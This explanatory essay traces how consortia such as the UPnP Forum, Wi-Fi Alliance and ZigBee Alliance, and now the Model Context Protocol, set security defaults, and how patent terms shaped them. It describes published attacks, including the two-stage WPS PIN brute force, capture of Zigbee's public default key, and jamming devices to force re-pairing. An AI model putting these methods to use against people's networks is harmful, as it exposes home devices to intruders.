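# How industry interoperability consortia shape safety defaults for AI agents

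## Who can set a default in a shared standard

Products from different companies work together only when they follow the same technical rules, such as those for message formats, radio channels and verifying a device's identity. A specification is the document that contains these rules. Companies often write one jointly through a consortium, a membership body that maintains the specification and may also license the patents behind it, test products and grant a logo to those that pass. Consortia wrote many of the rules that routers, light bulbs and door locks use to connect to one another in the home. Since late 2024, AI companies have been developing similar rules so that an assistant from one company can operate software from another. Each set of rules either covers security or leaves it to whoever builds the product.

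### Why rivals write rules together

Sony released its first Betamax video recorder in 1975. JVC released the incompatible VHS format a year later, and for years rental shops had to stock each film in both formats. In 1988 Sony gave in and began selling VHS machines. According to *What is a SSO?*, a guide on a website sponsored by the law firm Gesmer Updegrove, many technology companies had concluded by then that they needed to agree on technical details to succeed, and that the established standards bodies were too slow. Those bodies also promised to hear every interest group, and some companies felt their own needs got lost. From about 1987, companies founded many narrower groups, usually one for each commercial need.

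Consortium members are often direct competitors. Baron and Pohlmann (2013), in *Who Cooperates in Standards Consortia*, tested whether firms join to pool influence with makers of complementary technology against outsiders, or to settle disputes with rivals before the formal standards process starts. They compared the patents that firms held on the same standards and found that firms working on the same components were more likely to belong to the same consortium. They interpret this as evidence that rivals join to resolve conflicts early and avoid duplicating research. Their evidence concerns patents, and consortia that work alongside a formal body, so it bears on security only by inference. But if members are competitors with products to ship, each has a reason to resist a rule that its own design would fail.

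Formal standards organisations have a different membership. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, admits one national body per country, not companies or individuals. It circulates each draft standard to all its members for three months of comment and voting. In the United States, private organisations develop formal standards. *U.S. Standards System*, a guide on StandardsPortal.org, describes most of them as open and balanced, with due process for dissenters. It describes consortia as groups of like-minded participants who prioritise speed.

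Some consortium members also have more power than others. In one common structure, "Promoters" own and control the specification, while "Adopters" receive a licence to build products from it but have no say in its contents. Corporate customers rarely joined the early consortia, and individuals almost never did, so the people who depended on a specification usually had no vote on it. Consortia and the formal standards bodies are not fully separate, since ISO can fast-track a consortium's text into an international standard. Specifications from both kinds of body are for "voluntary use", as the US National Academies put it, so no company has to follow them unless something else requires it.

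### Agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol

A language model on its own produces text. Someone who asks it to arrange a meeting gets a list of steps and must then open the calendar, find the document and send the email themselves (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A tool is a function in another program that the model can call to do this work, for example by reading a calendar or searching a database. An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and calls tools, step after step, towards a goal that a person has set. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), by the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives the example of a travel assistant. From a prompt of a few words, it works out where the user is, finds the nearest international airport, retrieves the visa requirements, recommends flights and compiles an itinerary, using several tools and services.

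The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used set of rules for connecting models to tools. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The protocol defines three roles: the host is the AI application a person uses, the client is a connector inside the host, and the server is a program that offers tools, running either remotely or on the user's computer.

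A typical exchange starts when the client requests the server's list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and required inputs. The host passes the list to the model, which picks a tool. The client then sends the call, and the server runs the tool and returns a result for the model to read. All of this can happen without anyone's approval, and whether the user sees any of it depends on how the developers built the host.

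### What a safety default is

A safety default is what a product does about access, consent or protection when nobody changes a setting. For example, a door lock might open for any device on the home network, or only for devices the owner has paired with it. An assistant might delete a calendar entry as soon as the model calls the tool, or ask first. If a product offers both behaviours in a menu, the default is the one that applies unless the user chooses the other.

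An owner can fail to choose by leaving the settings alone, and a developer can fail to choose by never writing the check, which leaves the owner no setting to change. Specifications mainly influence the developer, through a small, fixed vocabulary.

### MUST, SHOULD and OPTIONAL

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines words such as "must" and "should" for the documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification uses the same definitions.

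MUST marks an absolute requirement. *Tools* (2026), a page in the current revision of the Model Context Protocol, states that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". Annotations are a server developer's descriptions of how a tool behaves, for instance that it only reads data. The rule is needed because a dishonest developer could attach that description to a tool that deletes data.

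SHOULD marks a recommendation, which a developer may depart from for valid reasons after understanding and weighing the consequences. Since its first version, the specification has included the sentence "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who is able to refuse a tool call (Model Context Protocol, 2024). Despite the word "always", a developer who decides that constant prompts annoy users can leave them out and still conform, and nobody checks whether the developer weighed the consequences.

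The first requirement in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) is "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", where authorization means checking that a client has permission to use a server. Under Bradner's definition of OPTIONAL, one vendor may include a feature "because a particular marketplace requires it" while another omits it. A product that has the feature must still work with products that lack it, except for what the feature itself provides. This is harmless for a file format, but for a security check it can produce lowest-common-denominator security, meaning protection at the level that the weakest product allowed on the network can meet.

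According to the overview page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), key words such as "must" have their defined force only in capitals. The same page has the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", with a lower-case "must", so by the page's own convention its firmest sentence about consent is not a formal requirement. The page also acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

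### Five places to fix a default

A manufacturer making a door lock for a smart-home hub might want to save money by leaving out the chip that stores secret keys. A developer writing a calendar tool for an AI assistant might want to publish it this week without building a login check. Five parties could stop them, each with a different kind of power over them.

The specification is the first place a default can be set. It can require a smart lock to encrypt every message with a key that it receives when it joins its hub, as the smart-home standard Matter does. A manufacturer that ignores this rule ends up with a lock the hub cannot understand, so the rule needs no separate enforcement. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a similar rule for logins. If the login service does not advertise PKCE, a safeguard which ensures that only the program that began a login can finish it, clients "MUST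 refuse to proceed".

One side of a connection can enforce a default only if it can observe whether the other side follows it. A calendar server cannot tell whether an assistant asked its user before deleting a meeting, because that check happens inside the host and the server receives the same message either way. A calendar developer who leaves out the login check breaks no rule, because authorization is optional. A consortium that owns patents can also enforce a default by licensing them only for products that comply.

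Certification tests check whether products follow a specification. A laboratory can test whether a smart lock opens for a device that the owner never paired. For a calendar tool, an automatic test can send a request with an expired login token and check that the server rejects it. Testing whether an AI assistant asks for consent is harder, since someone has to watch what appears on the screen. Examiners cannot fail a product for omitting something the specification makes optional, so a certificate guarantees little if the specification is weak. The penalty for failing is the loss of a logo or a listing. That hurts a lock manufacturer if shops or hub makers require the logo, but hardly affects a developer who can publish a calendar tool without one.

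Most developers don't write a protocol's code themselves but start from a shared library, often one that the protocol's maintainers supply. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol notes that its official libraries "abstract away many concerns" for developers. The people who write a library cannot force developers to keep its defaults, because developers can edit or replace the code. But they have unusually strong influence over developers who want to do the least work. If the sample calendar server requires a login from the start, a developer has to do extra work to remove the check. The lock manufacturer is influenced in the same way by the chip supplier's sample software, which may create a fresh pairing code for each unit or use one code for all of them. Mistakes spread the same way. Stanley, in *MCP security isn’t inevitable*, observes that thousands of servers copy the same patterns,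 so one weakness turns up in many organisations at once.

The platform is the product through which the user connects everything else, such as a smart-home hub or the AI application that acts as host. A hub's maker can refuse to connect a smart lock, connect it with a warning, or require a code before anyone opens the door by voice. The maker of an AI application can likewise refuse a calendar server that has no login, or ask the user before every deletion. The architecture page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent requirements. The NSA found that many MCP products make the user click "allow" before an action, while others cannot record such approvals. It also found that a server the user has already approved can often change what it does without a new prompt.

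Being refused by a popular hub may hurt a lock manufacturer more than losing a logo, because people who own the hub will buy a different lock. But platform companies have reasons to be lenient, since they want a long list of compatible products and few interruptions for the user. Sometimes they are the ones who prefer weaker safeguards.

Legislators can reach companies that never joined the consortium and do not care about its logo. They can ban the sale of a lock that ships with the same password in every unit, and let a regulator fine the seller or order a recall. But a statute has no force beyond the border, and it tends to use general terms that someone must turn into testable requirements. It also commonly applies from a set date, so it does not cover products already in people's homes. The calendar tool is harder to regulate than the lock. Its developer may be a hobbyist abroad who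 gives it away, so there is no sale to ban, and the company behind the assistant may be the only party legislators can reach.

The five can also reinforce one another. A hub maker may admit only certified locks, which makes a voluntary test a condition of doing business. A regulator may accept compliance with a specification as proof of compliance with the law. An item marked OPTIONAL in the specification can thus become mandatory in practice without a change to the text. Implementers can also ignore a MUST for years if nobody tests for it and no platform checks it.

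Makers of home devices have worked with specifications, tests, shared code, platforms and laws since about 1999, and developers of agent tools have done so since November 2024. In both fields, some products protected their users by default and others did not. Who decided this in each case, and what power did they have over a manufacturer or developer who wanted to offer less protection?

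## Home networks and radios that trusted every device, 1999 to 2015

Microsoft developed Universal Plug and Play (UPnP) in early 1999. Windows users could already plug in a printer and use it without changing any settings, and UPnP was meant to make home networks equally easy. Windows ME and a free Intel toolkit for Linux introduced it in mid-2000, and Windows XP included it from 2001. A consortium, the UPnP Forum, maintained the specifications and wrote a separate profile for each kind of device, certifying the router profile first. *Universal Plug and Play* (Hemel, 2006) examined what that profile let other devices do to a router.

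### How a program opened the router

A home router blocks connections from the internet that nobody inside the home has requested. This protects the computers behind it but also stops incoming video calls. To let a call through, the router has to open a port, a numbered entry point, and forward whatever arrives there to the right machine. Owners could set this up by hand in the router's settings, but UPnP let programs do it themselves. Online games opened ports this way, as did Microsoft's chat program, MSN Messenger, for webcam calls.

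The program first broadcasts a request for UPnP devices, and the router replies with the address of a file that lists its functions. The program then sends a command to open a port, giving the port number and the machine that should receive the traffic, and the router carries it out. The program never supplies a password or other proof of identity, and the router keeps no list of which devices may send which commands.

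The UPnP specification was vague about whether a device could open ports only to itself, and Hemel found that nearly all routers let any machine in the home open a port to any other. Some routers built on software from the chip maker Broadcom even accepted a destination outside the home, so an attacker could pass traffic through the victim's connection and hide where it came from. Owners had seldom chosen this behavior. The Alcatel/Thomson Speedtouch 510, long the standard modem of the Dutch telephone company KPN, came with UPnP switched on and no way to switch it off on its settings page.

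Hemel argued that an attacker already inside a home network could still gain by changing the router. He said the change took no special privileges and often survived a restart, and that an owner would notice an infected computer sooner than a reconfigured router, "especially when the router is complying with all standards it implements".

### Two security add-ons that few manufacturers built

The UPnP Forum already had a remedy when Hemel wrote. Carl Ellison of Intel had drafted it in *DeviceSecurity:0.93 Service Template* (2003), which gave every device its own password of about six characters, on a label or on the device's screen. The owner would type the password into an administration program, which then became the device's registered owner. After that, the device would ignore later attempts to claim it and would check each signed command against a list of permissions that the owner controlled.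 Ellison warned manufacturers not to use one password for a whole set of devices. The Forum approved version 1.0 in November 2003.

This add-on was optional for UPnP routers. By 2006, Hemel described products that had it as "very scarce, if they even exist beyond the prototype stage". The Forum acknowledged in its own documentation that "support and deployment of this standard has been extremely limited", according to CERT/CC's *Router devices do not implement sufficient UPnP authentication and security* (2015), a notice from a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws. The Forum blamed a cumbersome user experience and companies' reluctance to adopt advanced features such as digital certificates.

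Manufacturers also had a commercial reason not to require the new checks. A router that required them would have refused commands from every existing program, including the chat programs and games for which people wanted UPnP. Customers would have complained to the manufacturer, while competitors' routers kept working.

The UPnP Forum tried again with a new router specification, *InternetGatewayDevice:2 Device Template Version 1.01*. Iyer, Warrier and colleagues (2010) wrote in it that a router SHOULD support Device Protection, a service that checks identity and permissions, but their table of required and optional parts lists the service as optional. The Forum adopted Device Protection in February 2011.

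Contributors from Intel, Nokia and Orange Labs wanted the basic functions of the first version to keep working without any new protocol, but they also wanted to require authentication for functions that could create a security threat. They settled on a "Public" role, which needs no proof of identity and is meant for programs that open ports to their own machine. Riskier commands would need a login, so older programs would lose access to them. This answered part of Hemel's complaint, but only on routers whose manufacturers chose to implement Device Protection.

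### What an internet-wide scan found

From June to mid-November 2012, the security company Rapid7 sent a UPnP discovery request to every public IPv4 address about once a week (Moore, 2013, *Security Flaws in Universal Plug and Play*). A router should answer such requests only from inside the home, but more than 81 million addresses answered, or 2.2 per cent of all public IPv4 addresses. Internet providers reassign home addresses, so some routers were probably counted more than once.

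In December the team checked how many devices also exposed the interface that accepts commands. It randomly sampled 150,000 address blocks from the 2.2 million in which something had answered. The sample contained just over a million exposed devices, from which the team estimated a total of about 17 million. More than 1,500 vendors had made them.

The scan also found faults in shared code. Four software kits accounted for 73 per cent of the UPnP installations found. One, descended from Intel's toolkit, had a flaw that let an attacker run code on a device by sending it a single packet. About 23 million addresses were vulnerable to this. In its announcement, *Security Flaws in Universal Plug and Play* (2013), Rapid7 estimated that 40 to 50 million addresses were vulnerable to at least one of three kinds of attack. The developer of another kit, MiniUPnP, had fixed its flaws more than two years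 earlier, but over 330 products still contained the old version.

The UPnP Forum replied that the flaws were in old versions of other people's software, that neither its specifications nor its certification was at fault, and that UPnP was meant only for use inside the home. It was right that no specification told manufacturers to make devices respond to requests from the internet, and the 2010 router specification had advised against it unless the device had adequate access controls. But because the protocol did not require authentication, a manufacturer's configuration mistake gave strangers control of the router's ports. A login would have stopped most of them, though not those who exploited the software flaws. The certification had apparently not checked for outdated code, since the Forum was only then looking into test tools that would detect it.

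The Forum also urged manufacturers to adopt the second version of the router specification, by then more than two years old, "rather than the V1 that is deployed today". In March 2019 Trend Micro's *UPnP-enabled Home Devices and Vulnerabilities* counted about 1.65 million visible devices, but it used an existing search engine for connected devices, so its figure doesn't show how far the exposure had fallen since 2012.

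### Wi-Fi Protected Setup and the compulsory PIN

Wi-Fi routers had good encryption by the mid-2000s, but many owners never turned it on. The current edition (2020) of the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Wi-Fi Protected Setup Specification*, first issued in the 2000s, cites estimates that 60 to 70 per cent of people who set up a wireless network never configured its security. Tech Monitor reported research in which over 40 per cent of Wi-Fi users found the task moderately to very difficult.

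Manufacturers had responded with one-button schemes that didn't work with one another. According to Higgins in *Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS) Need To Know*, the Wi-Fi Alliance combined elements of five of them, from Buffalo, Broadcom, Atheros, Intel and Microsoft, into Wi-Fi Protected Setup. The Alliance announced it in August 2006 and began certifying products in early 2007.

Wi-Fi Protected Setup was an optional certification programme, so a company could sell a certified Wi-Fi router without it. To earn the Protected Setup certificate, though, a device had to support setup by PIN, an eight-digit number usually printed on a sticker. The PIN is mandatory in both Wi-Fi Alliance documents that describe the requirements, but they differ on the push button. The white paper, which Higgins quotes, required the button on routers but not on other devices, while *How does Wi-Fi Protected Setup work?*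 calls it optional on all of them.

One version of the PIN method let a laptop join a network by sending the router's own PIN over the air. If the PIN was right, the router sent back the network's password without the owner having to press anything or approve the request. *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup* (Viehböck, 2011) calculates how long it would take to guess the PIN.

The eighth digit of the PIN is a checksum that anyone can calculate from the other seven, so there are 10⁷ = 10,000,000 possible codes. At 1.3 seconds per attempt, which Viehböck took as typical, trying them all would take about 150 days. But the router checked the PIN in two halves, and an attacker could tell which half was wrong from the point at which the router broke off the exchange. The attacker could therefore find the first four digits in at most 10⁴ = 10,000 attempts, and the remaining three free digits in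 at most 10³ = 1,000. All 11,000 attempts would take just under four hours, and an average attack would take about two. A strong Wi-Fi password made no difference, because the router revealed it as soon as the PIN was right.

Viehböck tested four routers, three of them certified for Protected Setup. The certified D-Link and the uncertified TP-Link allowed unlimited PIN guesses. The certified Netgear slowed the attacker down, but an attack would still succeed in less than a day on average. The certified Linksys stopped responding to PINs after 2 to 150 failures, which he took to be a bug. Protected Setup was on by default in every device he had access to.

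The certification programme played a large part in this default. The specification defined the two-stage check, and manufacturers left the feature on and mostly failed to limit guesses. But the programme let manufacturers keep their certificates while allowing unlimited guesses, and a manufacturer that noticed the danger and removed the PIN method would have lost its certificate.

The Alliance then used certification to repair the damage. On 30 January 2012, five weeks after Viehböck published, it issued a revised specification that required a router with a fixed PIN to lock after at most ten consecutive failures until the owner intervened. Ten guesses cover only a thousandth of the possible first halves of the PIN. According to CERT/CC's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), the manufacturer Technicolor promised to add the lock to keep its certification. Its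 routers had previously locked for five minutes after five failures, and the company's own testing showed that an attacker could still try every PIN in about eight days. Routers already in homes needed new software from the manufacturer, and CERT/CC advised owners to turn the PIN method off.

### Zigbee's published key

The ZigBee Alliance, a consortium whose members included Samsung, Philips and Texas Instruments, developed Zigbee, a low-power radio standard for devices such as bulbs, sensors and locks. All devices on a Zigbee network encrypt their messages with a shared network key, and anyone who has that key can operate the network's lamps and door locks. The encryption is strong, but getting the key to a new device is hard, for example when a bulb from one manufacturer joins another manufacturer's hub. The hub has to send the key by radio, encrypted with something the bulb already knows.

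For home automation, the ZigBee Alliance chose a public default key, "ZigBeeAlliance09". *ZigBee Exploited* (Zillner, 2015) quotes the rule that a hub "shall" send the network key encrypted with this default key when the joining device is unknown or has no specific authorization. Manufacturers could add a separate key for each device, but they still had to support the default key. Anyone listening by radio when a device joins this way can therefore decrypt the network key.

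The ZigBee Alliance gave every certified manufacturer the same secret key for its lighting profile, and each signed a contract to keep it safe. According to Zillner, the key had apparently leaked onto internet forums. The profile also required the published key as a fallback, so an attacker might not have needed the secret one.

Zillner, a security auditor in Vienna, tested a home automation system, a lighting system and a door lock. All of them relied on the published key alone to protect the exchange, and none gave the owner a stronger option. The home automation system could not change its network key at all, so an owner who noticed an intruder on the network could not lock them out. Zillner concluded that the vendors "implement the minimum of the features required to be certified". Three kinds of product are too few to show how common this was, but even the maker of the door lock, which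 had the most reason to go beyond the minimum, had not done so.

Some of the software available to developers was no stricter. *ZigBee Smart Homes*, Zillner's talk about the same research, showed programmers' notes from ZBOSS, a software package that implements Zigbee. One, beside the code that answers a device's request for a key, read "Not sure: send unsecured?"

### What the same alliance required for electricity meters

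The ZigBee Alliance required much stronger security in its Smart Energy profile, which connects a household's electricity meter to displays, thermostats and appliances. Each device has its own install code, which the manufacturer prints on the device or its packaging. The customer or installer gives the code to the utility, which loads it into the meter, and the device and meter each calculate the same key from it. The network key is sent encrypted with that key, so an eavesdropper would need the key for that particular device to read it. The profile also requires each device to have a digital certificate, based on patented cryptography, so that the device and the meter can prove their identities to each other.

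The Alliance therefore had a solution that inexpensive Zigbee devices could run. Who buys the equipment probably explains much of the difference. A utility orders meters in very large numbers, can write security into the contract, and loses money if someone tampers with the readings. A shopper choosing a light bulb sees the price and perhaps a logo, but not how the bulb receives its key. This is an inference from the utilities' position, and their bargaining power may not be the whole explanation, since utilities also had staff and databases to handle the codes. Home users would have had to copy a code from each bulb into the hub, and many hubs had no screen or keypad.

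### Z-Wave's key of zeros

Z-Wave, a rival radio system for the home, had a similar weakness. In its first security layer, S0, the controller encrypted the network key with a temporary key of all zeros when sending it to a new device. Every device used the same temporary key, so anyone who recorded the pairing could decrypt the network key and then command the devices that relied on it. A later layer, S2, replaced this method.

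Many companies made Zigbee chips, but from 2008 a single company, Sigma Designs, owned the Z-Wave technology and sold its chips, so bargaining between rivals can't be the whole reason for such defaults. A wall switch with one button and no screen must be able to join a controller it has never connected to before, and the easiest way to allow this is to build the same constant into both.

### Why the weakest product set the level

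Each of these systems promised buyers that products from different companies would work together, so the method for connecting them had to suit the least capable product. Light bulbs have no keypad, most routers have no screen, and a chat program from 2001 couldn't supply a password that the protocol had never required. More capable products had to accept the same method to work with the rest, which resulted in lowest-common-denominator security.

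The Wi-Fi Alliance acknowledges in its specification that a network is only as secure as "the least secure method used for setting up any of the devices", and explains that it kept the weaker methods for devices without displays. Viehböck's attack shows that this understated the risk, since security depended on the weakest method the router allowed, whether or not anyone used it. An owner who typed a long password into every device and never used the PIN was still exposed, because the router accepted PINs from anyone in range.

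Adding a better method helps little while devices still accept the old one. Zillner pointed out that an attacker could jam a secure Zigbee join and wait for the devices to fall back to the published key. Preventing this kind of downgrade means removing the weaker method, which cuts off products people already own.

Manufacturers therefore gained little by building more than the minimum. As long as few products had the stronger method, a consortium could not require it without failing most of its members' products. The UPnP Forum faced this problem in 2003 and again in 2010.

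Some flaws were mistakes that cheap and old products do not explain. A router without a screen can still count wrong guesses, as the Wi-Fi Alliance required from 2012, and no old device needed routers to answer UPnP requests from the internet. The consortia could have tested for both flaws with little loss of compatibility.

### The case for easy set-up

Companies defended these choices by arguing that ease of set-up came first. The Wi-Fi Alliance described an industry "plagued by a high rate of support calls and retail equipment returns", so difficult set-up frustrated customers and cost its members money. The argument has some force for Protected Setup. If most households would otherwise have had no password, a network that takes hours to break into is an improvement. But the PIN was also on by default for people who had chosen a strong password, and it left them worse off.

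The companies' other defence was compatibility, which also mattered to their customers. Someone who bought a new router wanted their old game console to keep working, and would probably have blamed the router if it didn't.

The companies also argued that an attacker had to be nearby. According to Zillner, the Zigbee vendors also said that the key was exposed only briefly, during pairing. He answered that an attacker could prompt a new pairing by jamming the radio signal. The owner would see that a lamp no longer responded and pair it again while the attacker listened. With Protected Setup, the attacker only needed to leave a laptop within range for a few hours.

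Distance gave UPnP much less protection. CERT/CC noted that UPnP's designers had assumed a private network with only authorised users. By 2015, however, a researcher, Grant Harrelson, had reported that a malicious web page opened by someone at home could send commands to the router from inside the network. This was possible because many manufacturers used standard, easily guessed addresses for the control interface. CERT/CC knew of no full solution and suggested that owners consider switching UPnP off.

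The Zigbee home profile gave heating systems and door locks the same fallback key as light bulbs. The argument that an attacker had to be nearby was strongest for the bulbs, since few people would sit outside a house to switch off its lamps.

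## Patent terms and rival alliances, 2013 to 2016

Patents can give a consortium more power over a manufacturer than a logo does, because a company that uses a patented invention without permission risks a lawsuit. Consortium members often own patents on the technology they write into a specification, so they have to agree on terms for other companies to use it. In 2014, two rival alliances for connecting household devices had very different terms, and a founding member of one of them left, reportedly because of patents.

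### Kinds of patent licence

Manufacturers can avoid many patents by leaving out a feature or building it another way. Consortia worry about the patents that nobody can avoid while following the specification, known as necessary or essential patents, because their owners could demand a high price from every manufacturer. Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth Patent/Copyright License Agreement* (2016), the contract for members of the Bluetooth consortium, counts a patent claim as necessary only if there is "no technically reasonable non-infringing alternative".

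Some consortia let patent owners charge for licenses, but only on reasonable and non-discriminatory (RAND) terms. Under the Z-Wave Alliance's *Intellectual Property Rights Policy* (2020), terms are reasonable if they are no more onerous than those the owner could have obtained on the open market had the patent not been in the specification. They are non-discriminatory if companies in similar circumstances get substantially identical terms. Neither definition sets a price, so the parties still have to negotiate one. In 2007 a member at Microsoft's address in Redmond chose RAND terms for a low-power UPnP specification, according to the UPnP Forum's *Necessary IP Declarations*. Sigma Designs, which bought the Z-Wave technology, made a similar offer to the Internet Engineering Task Force for another standard and reserved the right to charge a royalty.

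Patent royalties can be small. The *Necessary Claims Declaration* (2004) from Certicom, a cryptography company, set the royalty at half a US cent per Zigbee chip or device, or $5,000 for a million light bulbs. Certicom also offered to join a patent pool, in which several owners license their patents together for one fee. Each owner would have received a share in proportion to its contribution.

An outside administrator can run this kind of licensing instead of the consortium. Sisvel's *Wi-Fi MM Sublicence Agreement* sets a royalty for each product in one such programme for Wi-Fi patents, with a reduced "Compliant Rate" for manufacturers that commit no material breach. The discount depends on keeping to the contract, whether or not the router is secure.

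Other consortia ask their members to license patents for free. Under Thread Group's *Intellectual Property and Confidentiality Policy* (2016), the companies behind Thread, a low-power home network, license their necessary patents to one another without royalties but grant nothing to outsiders. The FIDO Alliance publishes specifications that let people log in without a password. According to its *FIDO IPR Summary for Proposed Standard Specifications issued after January 1, 2020* (2020), members who worked on a specification promise a royalty-free licence to anyone in the world, although they can exclude particular patents during a 90-day period. Z-Wave members also get at least 60 days to hold patents back. A member that misses the deadline agrees by default to license for free.

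A free patent licence may cover only certain products. FIDO members grant commercial rights only for complete implementations of the specification. The Bluetooth, Thread and Z-Wave licences cover only products that have passed each consortium's own tests, so a security rule for certification could become a condition for using the patents.

### AllSeen and the Open Interconnect Consortium

The AllSeen Alliance started in December 2013 as a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software. Its members wanted appliances, phones and sensors to find and operate one another regardless of brand. They built on AllJoyn, a software framework that a subsidiary of the chip maker Qualcomm had written and was contributing, according to the Linux Foundation's *Technology Leaders Establish the AllSeen Alliance to Advance the 'Internet of Everything'*.

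AllJoyn's copyright licence let anyone use the code, but AllSeen had no rule about patents. A company could put the code in a washing machine without knowing whether Qualcomm or another contributor would later ask for royalties. Qualcomm tried to calm this worry in June 2014. In *About AllJoyn*, Rob Chandhok, a senior vice president there, wrote that Qualcomm did not intend to make money from its contributions through a patent licensing programme (Chandhok, 2014). The post was not a legal commitment, and a note under it described such posts as their authors' personal opinions.

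Atmel, Broadcom, Dell, Intel, Samsung and Wind River founded the rival Open Interconnect Consortium (2014), which announced its formation on 8 July 2014. ETCentric's *Broadcom Bows Out of Intel's Open Interconnect Consortium* reported that members had to contribute code and give up the right to sue over it. Gary Martz, an Intel employee and the consortium's spokesman, said Intel could not join AllSeen because the alliance had no patent policy.

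Broadcom left the new consortium within about three months. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom leaves Internet of Things group it helped found* (2014) noted that nobody had given an official explanation. The technology site GigaOm quoted an anonymous source who said Broadcom objected to the patent terms. Tech Monitor presented the dispute as the established cause, but its story also followed GigaOm's reporting. Martz confirmed that Broadcom had left and that the terms existed, which makes the explanation plausible but does not confirm the motive. The consortium had grown to 85 members by then, so other companies evidently found the terms acceptable.

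AllSeen adopted its first patent policy in January 2015, and it took effect on 29 April. Companies that contributed code pledged not to assert their patents against certified products that used it. Manufacturers paid no royalties and did not have to be members, according to Datamation's *Linux Foundation's AllSeen IoT Alliance Opens Up IP Policy* (2015). In TechCentral.ie's *AllSeen IoT group acts to head off patent wars* (2015), Philip DesAutels, who ran AllSeen's work on connected devices, said the policy took a long time because the alliance first had to work out what a certified product must be able to do and what would be optional.

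By then the Open Interconnect Consortium had zero-royalty terms and distributed its code, IoTivity, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Martz pointed out that AllSeen had written its own terms instead of using an existing licence, so companies would have to review unfamiliar wording before taking part. DesAutels replied that no existing licence met the alliance's needs.

Patent terms probably gave the founders of Intel's group one good reason to stay separate from AllSeen, and commercial rivalry gave them another. Intel had a legitimate concern about patents, since nothing stopped an AllSeen contributor from charging for them later. But Qualcomm competed with Intel in chips, and joining AllSeen meant building on Qualcomm's software. If the missing patent policy had been the main obstacle, Intel could have joined after January 2015, yet the two groups stayed apart until they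 merged in 2016 as the Open Connectivity Foundation. This evidence is imperfect, because Intel's group had its own members and code by 2015 and had less to gain from switching. Broadcom is the only company that these accounts describe as leaving over the terms.

### Who joined, and whose code they used

Patent terms could change a consortium's security rules by changing its membership, since companies that stay out cannot argue for stronger or weaker security inside it. AllSeen's experience suggests this effect was modest. More than 110 companies joined before it had a patent policy, and DesAutels told Datamation that the lack of one had not held them back. Among them was ADT, a home-security company with more reason than most to care how locks and alarms behave.

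Broadcom's departure could have mattered more, because it was a major supplier of Wi-Fi chips and Hemel had found dangerous UPnP behaviour in routers built on its software. Press accounts of its exit describe no disagreement about security, and outsiders could not tell whether it would have pushed for stronger defaults, resisted them or taken no interest.

Patent terms also influence which code manufacturers copy, and the code they copy comes with its own defaults. Rapid7's scan had shown how widely one flaw in shared UPnP software could spread. In 2014, a manufacturer choosing between AllJoyn and IoTivity had a legal reason to prefer IoTivity, regardless of their security designs. After AllSeen's new policy took effect, a manufacturer got the patent pledge only if it used AllJoyn and certified its product. eWeek's *AllSeen Unveils Patent Policy for AllJoyn IoT Code* quoted DesAutels as saying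 the policy covered patents "required to implement their contribution in a certified AllJoyn implementation".

That condition gave manufacturers a reason to stay close to the shared code, including any protection it enabled. But the condition treated all departures alike, so a developer who hardened the code and never sent the result for testing fell outside the pledge, as did one who removed the protection to save time.

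The ZigBee Alliance's rules created a similar problem for developers of free software. In Electronic Design's *Zigbee Surprise 2*, the Alliance explained that a company selling Zigbee software had to be a member, while someone who gave it away did not. But an incomplete implementation had no patent protection, and its author might owe royalties to members. A hobbyist who wrote only the parts of Zigbee needed for a well-protected light switch could therefore face a legal risk that others avoided by buying a certified chip, whose maker had paid at least $3,500 for membership.

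After the merger, the Open Connectivity Foundation's *Intellectual Property Rights Policy* (2017) limited necessary patents to those that a product would infringe by meeting the specification's formal requirements. It excluded implementation examples unless the consortium had expressly marked them as covered. If an unmarked example showed a safer way to pair a lock than the requirements demanded, a manufacturer that copied it could not count on a free licence for the extra step.

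These are inferences from the patent terms. Coverage of the two alliances did not compare the security of AllJoyn and IoTivity products, so it cannot show whether the terms led manufacturers to better or worse code.

### Did elliptic-curve patents hold back better security?

Elliptic-curve cryptography lets two devices agree on a secret key, or prove their identities, with less computing than older public-key methods, so it suits small, cheap chips. Certicom held patents in the field and joined the ZigBee Alliance early, which makes Zigbee a good test of whether patents delayed the adoption of a stronger method. The home automation profile relied on a published key, and manufacturers may have chosen this design to avoid paying Certicom.

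Certicom's 2004 declaration does not support that suspicion. It listed two patent applications that bore on the draft Zigbee security specification, and the claims it set out did not mention elliptic curves. One application covered a way of labelling each message with its security level, so that the receiving device could determine how to process it. The other had no claims yet, and Certicom described it only as relating to "particular cryptographic mechanisms".

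The fee also applied too widely to favour a weak method. Certicom said that its labelling patent covered all the protected messages on two layers of the Zigbee system. A manufacturer would therefore have owed half a cent whether a bulb received its network key under the published key or had a secret key of its own, and could have avoided the fee only by leaving out the security services.

Zigbee adopted elliptic-curve methods where its members wanted them. The certificates in the Smart Energy profile for electricity meters use a Certicom technique. Certicom's service issues them to makers of certified products, and each certificate ties a device's hardware address and manufacturer to a pair of cryptographic keys. Patents therefore did not keep the method out of the consortium. They may still have made it unattractive for a cheap bulb, but so may the cost of the certificates or the trouble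 of entering install codes, and the surviving documents do not separate these reasons. Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Governing Documents and Support from The Alliance* warns that the 2004 declarations concern historic specifications and an older patent policy, so they are even weaker evidence for the products of the 2010s.

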